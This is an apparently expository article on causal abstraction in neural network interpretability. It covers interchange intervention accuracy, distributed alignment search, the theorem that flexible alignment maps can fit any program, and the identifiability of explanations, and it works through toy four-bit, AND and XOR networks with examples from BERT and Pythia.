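In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a source input, records some activations, and writes them into a run on a base input. They then make the matching swap in the claimed program and compare its output with the network's. This method uses only values that occur when the network runs, unlike most numbers a researcher could write into a neuron.

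Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. Take (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,6) as the source. Replacing the base's first sum, 3, with the source's first sum, 9, and then adding the base's third number should give 9 + 3 = 12. The unaltered answers are 6 and 15, so a network that outputs 12 has combined parts of the two calculations as the program describes.

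Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the program predicts. For one variable and a set D of equally likely inputs, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{b \in D}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output} = \text{program's output, after the swap from } s \text{ into } b\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. A set of 16 inputs gives 16 × 16 = 256 swaps for each variable.

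### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a ReLU network that does the same task as the four-bit program. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, with no biases. The formulas below show all the nonzero weights, which are 1 or −1 in the hidden layers and 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 in the output layer.

In the first hidden layer, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two bits match; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. The neurons h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃) do the same for the last two bits.

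The second hidden layer and the output are

- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
- g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = h₁ + h₂
- g₄ = h₃ + h₄
- y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

If both pairs match, every activation is 0 and so is y. If exactly one pair matches, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither matches, the sum is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. Reading 0 as "alike" and anything above 0 as "not alike" therefore gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. With +0.99 in place of −0.99, the network would wrongly output 1.98 on the four inputs in which neither pair matches.

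(For bits, the last two weights could just as well be 0. They matter for inputs with a wider range. On (5,0,1,0), where neither pair matches, g₁ is 4, and only the subtraction brings the output back to 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the same pattern in a larger network that compares shapes, each coded as two numbers.)

The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the program.

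Take (1,1,1,1) as the base and (1,0,1,1) as the source, and swap the neurons for B₁:

1. On the base, the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,0) and the output is 0, "alike".
2. On the source, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.
3. Writing these two values into the base run makes the first hidden layer (1,0,0,0).
4. The second hidden layer becomes (1,0,1,0).
5. The output is 1·1 − 0.99·1 = 0.01, "not alike".

In the program, B₁ is 0 on the source and B₂ is 1 on the base. They differ, so the program also outputs "not alike".

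The source also gives "not alike" on its own, so this swap might seem only to copy the source's answer. Using (1,0,1,0) as the source rules that out. Neither of its pairs matches, so the network normally answers "alike", as it does for the base. The swap again makes the first hidden layer (1,0,0,0), and the output is 0.01. This means "not alike", as the program predicts, even though each input gets "alike" on its own.

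Unlike the program, the network records which bit of a mismatched pair is the 1. The pair (1,0) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, while (0,1) gives the reverse. The alignment maps both states to B₁ = 0, which is valid only if they have the same effect on the rest of the calculation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) makes it a precondition for any such test that states with the same label lead to the same labelled result under intervention. These two states meet that condition because the later layers use only the sum h₁ + h₂.

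For the same reason, all 256 swaps for B₁ and all 256 for B₂ succeed. The claim also covers swapping both variables at once from two different sources, and all 16³ = 4,096 of these swaps succeed too. Double swaps are worth testing because some wrong programs pass when only one variable changes at a time.

### A rival with the same outputs

A rival program pairs the bits differently. It compares bit 1 with bit 3 to get D₁, compares bit 2 with bit 4 to get D₂, and outputs 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

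The rival program, like the first, outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is even. The two programs give the same output on all 16 possible inputs, so testing their outputs can't favour either one.

We can decide between them by examining the hidden activations. The two bits in each of the network's pairs match on both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0), so the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,0) for both inputs, and every later activation is the same too. But D₁ is 1 on the first input, where bits 1 and 3 are both 0, and 0 on the second, where bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0. No rule for reading the hidden activations, however complicated, can give two answers for the same activations, so no hidden state in the network carries D₁. The same two inputs rule out D₂ and the third way of pairing the bits, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3.

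Swaps also show the failure. Suppose someone reads D₁ from h₁ and h₂. Swapping these neurons' activations from (1,1,0,0) into (0,0,0,0) changes nothing, because they are 0 in both runs, so the network still answers "alike". The rival claim predicts "not alike", since D₁ becomes 0 while D₂ stays at 1. Its predictions are right for 128 of the 256 swaps, or 50%, the same as guessing.

The argument from identical activations was short because this network discards information. It keeps whether bits 1 and 2 match and, if not, which is larger, but it doesn't keep whether a matching pair was two 0s or two 1s. If a network's layers keep everything about the input, any intermediate value can in principle be recovered from them, so restrictions on the alignment map matter much more.

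A perfect swap score is also slightly weaker than causal abstraction, because it compares only the outputs after an intervention, while causal abstraction compares all the variables. The padded doubling network described earlier has a spare neuron with activation ReLU(x − 1) that doesn't affect the answer. Someone could propose a program that doubles x and also computes an unused value e, which is 1 if x is 0 and 0 otherwise. If they read e from the spare neuron, every swap succeeds, since neither the neuron nor e affects any output. But the neuron is 0 on both input 0 and input 1, where e differs, so e can't be read from it and the program doesn't meet the full definition.

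The post *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* compares three ways of testing explanations like these and concludes that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. A report that an explanation passed an intervention test is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

### Rotating the activations first

Geiger, Harding and Icard built the four-bit network so that two neurons would hold each comparison. But in a trained network, each neuron usually contributes to several values and each value is spread over many neurons. Swapping a few whole neurons then moves parts of several values at once.

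Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with two neurons. Their network computes "and": it should answer "true" only if both input bits are 1. Its hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. If you plot the inputs as points on a page, the hidden neurons hold the coordinates of those points after a 20° turn. The network is right on all four inputs.

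The proposed program stores the first bit, then the second, and then combines them. Suppose h₁ stands for the first bit and h₂ for the second. If the base input is (0,1) and the source input is (1,1), swapping the first bit gives the program two 1s, so it outputs "true". The network gets h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. Its total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and it outputs "false".

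The program is correct, but the alignment is wrong. Turning the hidden activations back by 20° gives two new coordinates:

$$r_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad r_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2.$$

Swapping r₁ instead of h₁ changes the base's r from (0,1) to (1,1). Rotating this forward gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, for a total of 0.08, and the network outputs "true".

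One direction in the space of activations stores the first bit, though no single neuron does. A rotation changes the coordinates so that this direction becomes an axis. It loses no information, because the researcher can always reverse it.

A real layer has many more dimensions, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds one by trial and correction:

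1. The researcher chooses a program, a layer, and a number of coordinates for each program variable.
2. They make a large set of swaps, each with a base, one or more sources, and the output that the program predicts.
3. For each swap, the computer rotates the base and source activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back.
4. The rest of the network runs from there. The computer compares its output with the prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error.

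For one variable, step 3 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-P) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where R is the rotation, P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to 0, and I − P does the opposite. The network's weights and the program stay fixed throughout, so the search changes only the alignment map.

Searching without rotations is slow as well as limited. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimated that trying every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

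### Pairs of pairs in a trained network

Their main experiment uses the four-bit task with arbitrary objects instead of bits. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to output whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to only one. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality and use it to study abstract thought, because it requires judging a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons have not, and that some researchers expected neural networks to fail to generalise on such tasks.

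Geiger, Wu and colleagues represented each object as a list of random numbers and trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1.92 million examples. The network reached 100% accuracy, even on objects it had never seen, so memorising particular objects can't explain its success.

They then tested three programs that each solve the task perfectly. The first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. The second compares only the first pair as a separate step and does everything else at the end. The third computes only the identity of the first object as an intermediate value and does all the comparing at the end. For each program, they trained rotations on 640,000 swaps.

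They compared DAS with two methods that use whole neurons. One tried blocks of neighbouring neurons and kept the best. The other took the rotation that DAS had learned and replaced it with the closest assignment of whole neurons. These are the accuracies in the first hidden layer, with the best DAS setting for each program:

| Intermediate values in the program | DAS | Best block of neurons | Closest whole-neuron version |
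|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Half of the correct answers were "true" and half "false", so 0.50 is chance. The third program predicts every output of the network but predicts the results of swaps no better than chance. The first two programs are compatible, because a network that makes both comparisons also makes the first one. Without a rotation, the first program would have scored 0.60 or 0.73, and a researcher might have rejected it.

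For the program with both comparisons, the best accuracy also fell in later layers, to 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third. We would expect this if the network makes the comparisons early and has merged them into a single answer by the end.

These figures are the best of three runs and come from the swaps used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat favourable to the method. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights to check whether it could produce high scores there. In small networks, it couldn't raise the accuracy above chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, the accuracy did rise, because the search had so much random structure to choose from. They took these results as reassurance that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results are also a reason to distrust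 a high score in a very wide layer unless the same search fails on an untrained network of the same width.

Even with a perfect score, the coordinates for "the first two objects are the same" might hold the two objects themselves, with the comparison made later. Swapping the coordinates would transfer the fact in either case. So the researchers searched inside those coordinates for a smaller set that held the identity of the first object. The accuracy was only 0.50 or 0.51, so the network had reduced the two objects to a single relation.

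Their second experiment had a different result. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", because taxis are cars. The program has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a "not", which reverses the answer. DAS found an alignment in the ninth layer with an accuracy of 1.00. But when the researchers searched inside the coordinates for the first variable, they found the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so those coordinates stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

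For the equality network, it is fair to say that the first hidden layer computes whether the objects match and the network then uses the result. For BERT, the evidence supports the claim that the swapped coordinates carry the information that determines whether one word implies the other, but the network may not compute that relation until later.

DAS still requires the researcher to choose the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns that number along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits that work with making swaps practical beyond small, controlled settings.

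### When two inputs always agree

The results of a swap test depend on which inputs the researcher uses. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The system copies X₁ to an intermediate value X₃ and then copies X₃ to the output. X₂ has no effect on the output.

Suppose the domain contains only (0,0) and (1,1), so the two inputs are always equal. Someone proposes a program in which an input Y₁ determines Y₂, and Y₂ determines the output. They correctly read Y₂ from X₃, but wrongly read Y₁ from X₂.

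The program passes every test on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), which supports the claim that X₂ causes the output. X₂ equals X₁ on both inputs, so it predicts X₃ and the output perfectly. Fixing X₃ at 1 on (0,0) changes the output to 1, and the matching change to Y₂ has the same effect in the program. But on (1,0), which is outside the tested domain, the program predicts 0 and the system outputs 1.

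In the comments, one reader asked whether this was just the usual dependence on input assumptions. The reader argued that for any finite set of tested inputs, someone can build a second system that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more, so a valid explanation of the first system fails for the second. The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising, but complained that the explanation is wrong about the mechanism on (0,0) and (1,1), before anyone tries a new input.

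Another reader defended explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs, because a network may use a method that works on typical inputs and fails on contrived ones. But such an explanation should state its conditions, in this case "x₁ = x₂". The author replied that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the explanation good.

Both of them seem right, but about different things. Adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" stops anyone from using the program on (1,0), but the cause given in the program is still wrong. The tests support a weaker claim, that the output depends on the value X₁ and X₂ share. To find out which of the two matters, a researcher has to test inputs where they differ.

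The four-bit network has the same weakness. If we restrict its domain to the eight inputs on which bits 2 and 3 agree, comparing bit 1 with bit 3 is the same as comparing bit 1 with bit 2, and comparing bit 2 with bit 4 is the same as comparing bit 3 with bit 4. The rival program, which was right on only half of the swaps before, now passes all 64 swaps for each of its variables, although the network's weights still compare bit 1 with bit 2. The restriction has removed (1,1,0,0), one of the two inputs that showed the rival was wrong.

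A stated domain should specify which parts of the input vary independently, as well as how large the inputs can be. For addition, "all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99" does both, because it gives the range and includes every combination. If a researcher tested an addition network only on sums such as 7 + 7 and 31 + 31, they couldn't tell whether it added the two numbers or doubled one and ignored the other.

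An average accuracy can hide this kind of structure even when the domain is wide enough. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at the individual swaps and dividing the inputs into regions where an explanation works and regions where it doesn't. For example, the rival program's accuracy over all 16 inputs is 50%, which looks like chance. But the inputs fall into two groups of eight, depending on whether bits 2 and 3 are equal. Swaps within either group always match the rival's prediction, and swaps between the groups never do. A researcher who saw that pattern would know to look at bits 2 and 3, but the pattern would appear only if the test set included both groups.

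## Limiting how a program's variables may be read into a network

The swap tests described so far read a program's variables from whole neurons or from directions found by rotation. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible alignment maps, and extra flexibility can raise the best available score but never lower it. If the map is flexible enough, even a perfect score is no evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

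### A rock that adds

Philosophers ran into this problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. In 1967 Hilary Putnam suggested, roughly, that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states so that the steps match. Putnam himself in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the argument further back, to Ian Hinckfuss.

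A rock warming in the sun is 20°C at noon, 21°C at one o'clock and 22°C at two. We can map 20°C to "the units digits add up to 15", 21°C to "write 5 and carry 1" and 22°C to "the answer is 125". Under this mapping, the rock has carried out the column method for 57 + 68, and with other labels it would have carried out any other sum.

David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation usually have parts. In column addition, the digit and the carry are separate values. He required each value to have its own part of the physical system, and those parts to affect one another as the values do in the program. The rock fails this test because its temperature is a single number with no separate part for the carry, so nobody can change the carry alone and get 115.

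Interchange interventions test this kind of condition, but causal abstraction solves the rock's problem only if there is some limit on what a researcher may count as a part. A part can span several neurons. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues rotated the activations of their "and" network, the part that held the first input bit was a direction across two neurons.

### Any program for the task

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a researcher with an unrestricted map can align a network with any program that solves the same task. They don't discuss the philosophers' triviality arguments, but Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger one, because it holds even when the alignment meets the causal conditions that were supposed to rule out trivial cases.

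The set-up is the one used in distributed alignment search, except that the map need not be a rotation. The theorem allows any reversible function, however irregular, and assumes the following:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are countable, and so are digital images.
- Different inputs leave different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
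- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is large enough for the program. Each variable needs a neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and each layer needs at least one neuron to spare.
- The network gives the right answer on every input, and so does the program.

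The most important assumption here is that different inputs produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights meet it with probability 1. ReLU neurons and narrow layers can violate it because both can discard information. To check a trained network, the researchers ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

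To see how the proof works, suppose a network has memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and never computes a carry. It meets the assumptions, and a researcher wants to find the carry in one of its layers.

1. The researcher records the activations for every input and gives each set new coordinates, chosen so that no two inputs share a value in any coordinate. Any single coordinate now identifies the input.
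2. They assign one coordinate to the carry. Because it identifies the input, a lookup table can convert it into the right carry, which is 1 for 57 + 68 and 0 for 21 + 34.
3. They swap the carry coordinate from 21 + 34 into 57 + 68. One coordinate now belongs to 21 + 34 and the others to 57 + 68. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the researcher is free to decide which activations it converts back into.
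4. The column method predicts 115. The researcher picks activations that make the rest of the network answer 115, such as a set very close to the one that 57 + 58 produces.
5. They do the same for every other mixture, using different activations each time so that the map stays reversible. They never run out, because the activations that give a particular answer include a continuous region with uncountably many points, while the mixtures are countable.

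For programs with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to store the earlier variables.

The network now passes every swap test for a carry that it never computes. To build the map, the researcher had to identify both inputs, work out what the column method predicts and choose activations that produce that result, so the column method is in the map.

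The four-bit network from the previous section avoids this because it loses information. Its 16 inputs produce only nine different sets of activations in the first hidden layer. The rival program, which compares bit 1 with bit 3, has to distinguish some inputs that produce the same activations, so it stays excluded however flexible the map is.

This protection is fragile because adding a neuron that has no effect on the output can remove it. Suppose we add a fifth neuron to that layer that computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄ and has no outgoing connections. The network's outputs don't change, but each of the 16 inputs now produces a different set of activations in the layer. The construction above then gives a map under which the rival passes every swap.

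### Flexible maps on untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but a computer may not be able to find it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. They compared maps that use whole neurons, rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which also allow reflections) and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it. They scored every map on swaps not used in its training.

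With rotations, accuracy for the program with both comparisons dropped in the third layer, as in the original experiment, but with the reversible network it stayed close to perfect in every layer. The third layer therefore keeps enough information for a flexible map to recover both comparisons, and the drop is evidence only about what a rotation can recover. The network may still merge its two comparisons into one answer by that layer, as the drop had seemed to suggest.

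They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most flexible map still reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

One program, whose only intermediate value is the identity of the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem nevertheless implies that a perfect map exists if the network under study meets the assumptions. When the researchers trained the reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of those same swaps right. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on. They concluded that the reversible network was probably too small to express such a complicated map, which would mean that the limit on the map's size had excluded a bad explanation by accident.

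Their other experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences like the earlier one about John giving Mary the drink. The proposed program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names in the completed sentence follow the order ABAB, as in that example, or ABBA. The program answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

Only the two larger models learned this task, but Sutter and colleagues aligned the program with models of every size by using a reversible network as the map. Accuracy was 100% for models with random weights. The two smaller models scored somewhat lower after training than before it.

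In the largest model, the flexibility needed for a high score fell during training. The model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training started. Reversible networks with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

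The method succeeds on models that can't do the task, even though the theorem assumes that the network gets every answer right, because interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, a flexible map can make the network give whatever answer the program predicts. Causal abstraction also covers runs without a swap, where converting the activations into new coordinates and back changes nothing, so no map can correct a wrong answer. An untrained model can therefore score 100% on swaps while failing the output claim, and the program is then not a causal abstraction of it.

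A report of swap accuracy should therefore include the network's ordinary accuracy. That would expose the untrained models but not the memorising network, whose ordinary answers are all correct.

### Choosing a limit

The tightest limit is to read each variable from whole neurons. The researcher chooses which neurons stand for a variable and fits nothing else, so the mapping itself has little room to encode the program. The usual objection, which led to distributed alignment search, is that trained networks spread each variable over many neurons.

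Several studies in 2026 found neurons in language models to be much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break activations into simpler pieces. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job in the model Qwen3-32B, and another 7% have two related jobs. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He warns that the new figure depends on how many of the weaker activations one examines and on what counts as one job.

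Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

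These results make whole neurons a sensible first choice for language models, but they don't establish that each variable in a program has its own neuron, or even its own small group of neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

An alignment map made of whole neurons may be easy to read entry by entry, but in a large model it may have so many entries that its length becomes a problem. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons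 needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

Linear maps, such as rotations, allow a variable to occupy any set of directions. They are a good choice because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so if a variable lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out with a single weighted sum. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that located variables this way in tasks from arithmetic to syntax and game playing. The proof above also fails when only linear maps are allowed, because a rotation that fits some swaps determines what happens in all the others.

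Linear maps still leave more freedom in wider layers. Choosing k directions in a layer of n neurons means setting k(n − k) numbers, so eight directions take 64 numbers in a layer of 16 neurons and 32,704 in a layer of 4,096. This fits Geiger, Wu and colleagues' finding that rotations could raise scores on untrained networks only when the layer was very wide. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

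A linear map also misses variables that a network stores in some other way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, the direction of the activations encoded the symbol and their size encoded its position. If a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along the same line, so no choice of directions could separate them. The researchers called these "onion" representations.

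Other supposed exceptions are less clear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which doesn't fit on one line but does fit in a plane, so a researcher can swap the variable by assigning it two coordinates. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, distinguish between features that are one-dimensional and features that behave linearly, and they consider linear behaviour much more important. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But most searches have looked only for linear variables, so we should expect them to have found mostly linear ones.

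A researcher who suspects an onion representation could allow non-linear maps up to a stated size, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, because a large enough probe can learn the task itself. Some proposed testing how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed reporting its complexity along with its accuracy. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled that argument, and they see no principled way to settle it for alignment maps either. The dilemma in their title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss what is there, while one who allows any map can find anything.

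A control on an untrained network helps with any of these limits. The researcher repeats the search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same kind of map and the same number of swaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of random networks. It compares this to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to social emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

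On the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map scores about 100% whether the model is trained or has random weights, so its score is no evidence that the model learned the ABAB program. Rotations score much higher on the trained model, and that difference needs an explanation. But it doesn't prove that the model learned the program, because training can make a variable easier to reach without making the model use it. Comparison with a random network can't rule that out.

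### Implementing a program without being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements a program if some translation of the network has the right causal structure, however contorted the translation is. They instead restrict what counts as a good explanation.

They illustrate the difference with a second system for the four-bit task. One part, P, compares bits 1 and 2. Another part, Q, computes the answer directly from all four bits. The output copies Q, so P affects nothing. The original program uses two comparisons, B₁ for the first pair and B₂ for the second. We can read B₁ from P, and read B₂ as 1 when P and Q are equal and 0 otherwise. Both readings are correct on all 16 inputs.

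Interventions are more awkward, because setting B₁ to 1 means fixing P at 1 and also rebuilding Q so that it compares only bits 3 and 4. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this as an implementation if the rules allow such translations. But they grant that we might not want to explain the system's success by saying it compares the two pairs.

They keep the broad definition because they think of causal explanation in terms of control. With a translation, a researcher can find the change to the system that matches any given change to the program, and for one system with one fixed set of inputs, they find it hard to see what else an explanation should provide. But researchers usually also want to know what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, or after further training. A good explanation is compact and predicts these things, and a translation is more likely to provide one if it follows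 the network's own way of storing information.

This is a reasonable way to use the word "implements", but it means that a claim about a network's steps adds almost nothing to a claim about its outputs. If a network meets the theorem's other assumptions, "it implements column addition" is true whenever the network is large enough and gets its sums right. Someone who reports that a network carries the one means more than that, and under this proposal the standard for good explanations has to supply all of the extra content.

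That standard does exclude some maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the Pythia models on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But they had also tested their successful maps for untrained models on new swaps, using names that appeared in training. The new inputs have to differ in a way that matters to the program, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

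Prediction also has to cover more than ordinary outputs, because the four-bit program and its rival agree on every input. A new input could favour one of them only if the researcher also makes a swap, using a map chosen beforehand. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't say which maps follow a network's own way of storing information, and they expect the answer to differ between kinds of system and task.

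Their claim about a single system with fixed inputs seems too generous to the translation. Overwriting P leaves the output unchanged on all 16 inputs, but if we overwrite the neurons for the first comparison in the four-bit network, so that a match becomes a mismatch or the reverse, the output flips every time. We can see this difference without new inputs or further training, as long as we don't rebuild Q during the test. So part of the restriction belongs in the step claim itself.

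Researchers should choose which kinds of map to allow before looking at the scores, and report that choice. The claim that neuron 12 in layer 3 stands for the carry, with an activation above 0.5 meaning 1, leaves nothing to adjust, so a high swap score would be strong evidence for it. The claim that some reversible function of layer 3 gives the carry is weaker, because it is true even of the network that memorised its sums.

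## Ruling out other programs that pass the same tests

A researcher who fixes the alignment map in advance can't build the claimed program into it, but a second program may still pass the same test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly call an explanation of a network identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. To find out whether explanations are usually identifiable, they studied networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

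### Every explanation of a small XOR network

Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways that researchers also use on larger models.

The circuit-first search (they call it "where-then-what") looks for a part of the network that does the task and then works out what that part computes. The researchers listed every possible circuit, deleted everything outside it and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that solved XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit neuron by neuron, looking for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fit the neuron's activations. A circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 for all 85. (A diagram in the same paper gives 25 instead, with no explanation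 of the difference. The larger figure is probably the right one, since 85 × 535.8 is 45,543 and a second XOR network had 114,230 interpretations across 59 circuits.)

The program-first search ("what-then-where") starts with a program and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, using interchange interventions as the test. The researchers tried only two programs on the first network:

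- The first computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 if both statements are true.
- The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either statement is true.

They found 159 ways of assigning these values to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each program. The two programs are competing explanations because the first distinguishes the input (0,0) from (1,1) but treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike, while the second does the opposite.

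Many of the 45,543 interpretations arise for a less interesting reason, which a smaller network can illustrate. Let h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1) and y = 3h₁ − 2h₂, where an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Number of inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 3 | 0 |

h₁ stands for "at least one" with a threshold of 0.5 and "both" with a threshold of 1.5. The same is true of h₂ with thresholds of 0.5 and 2. We can therefore read "at least one" from h₁ and "both" from h₂, or the other way round, and either reading gives the right answer on every input. One of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues list in full has this ambiguity. Its first neuron stands for "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321, and in each case its second neuron can take the other role.

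We can decide between the two readings of h₁ in the small network by copying its value on (0,1), which is 1, into a run on (0,0). If h₁ stands for "both", this swap should change nothing, because "both" is false on each input. But y rises from 0 to 3, so the network now answers 1, as the other reading predicts. The other reading also correctly predicts the result of every other single-neuron swap. We can exclude the "A but not B" program without any swap, because (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical hidden activations.

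Swapping 0 and 1 also added to the count of passing formulas in the researchers' second XOR network. They tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and only four passed. All four use the same two facts, whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Two of them, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same statement in different words. They use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged for some values, so it would be odd to call them incompatible explanations. The large totals therefore overstate the number of real rivals, though the first network had at least two.

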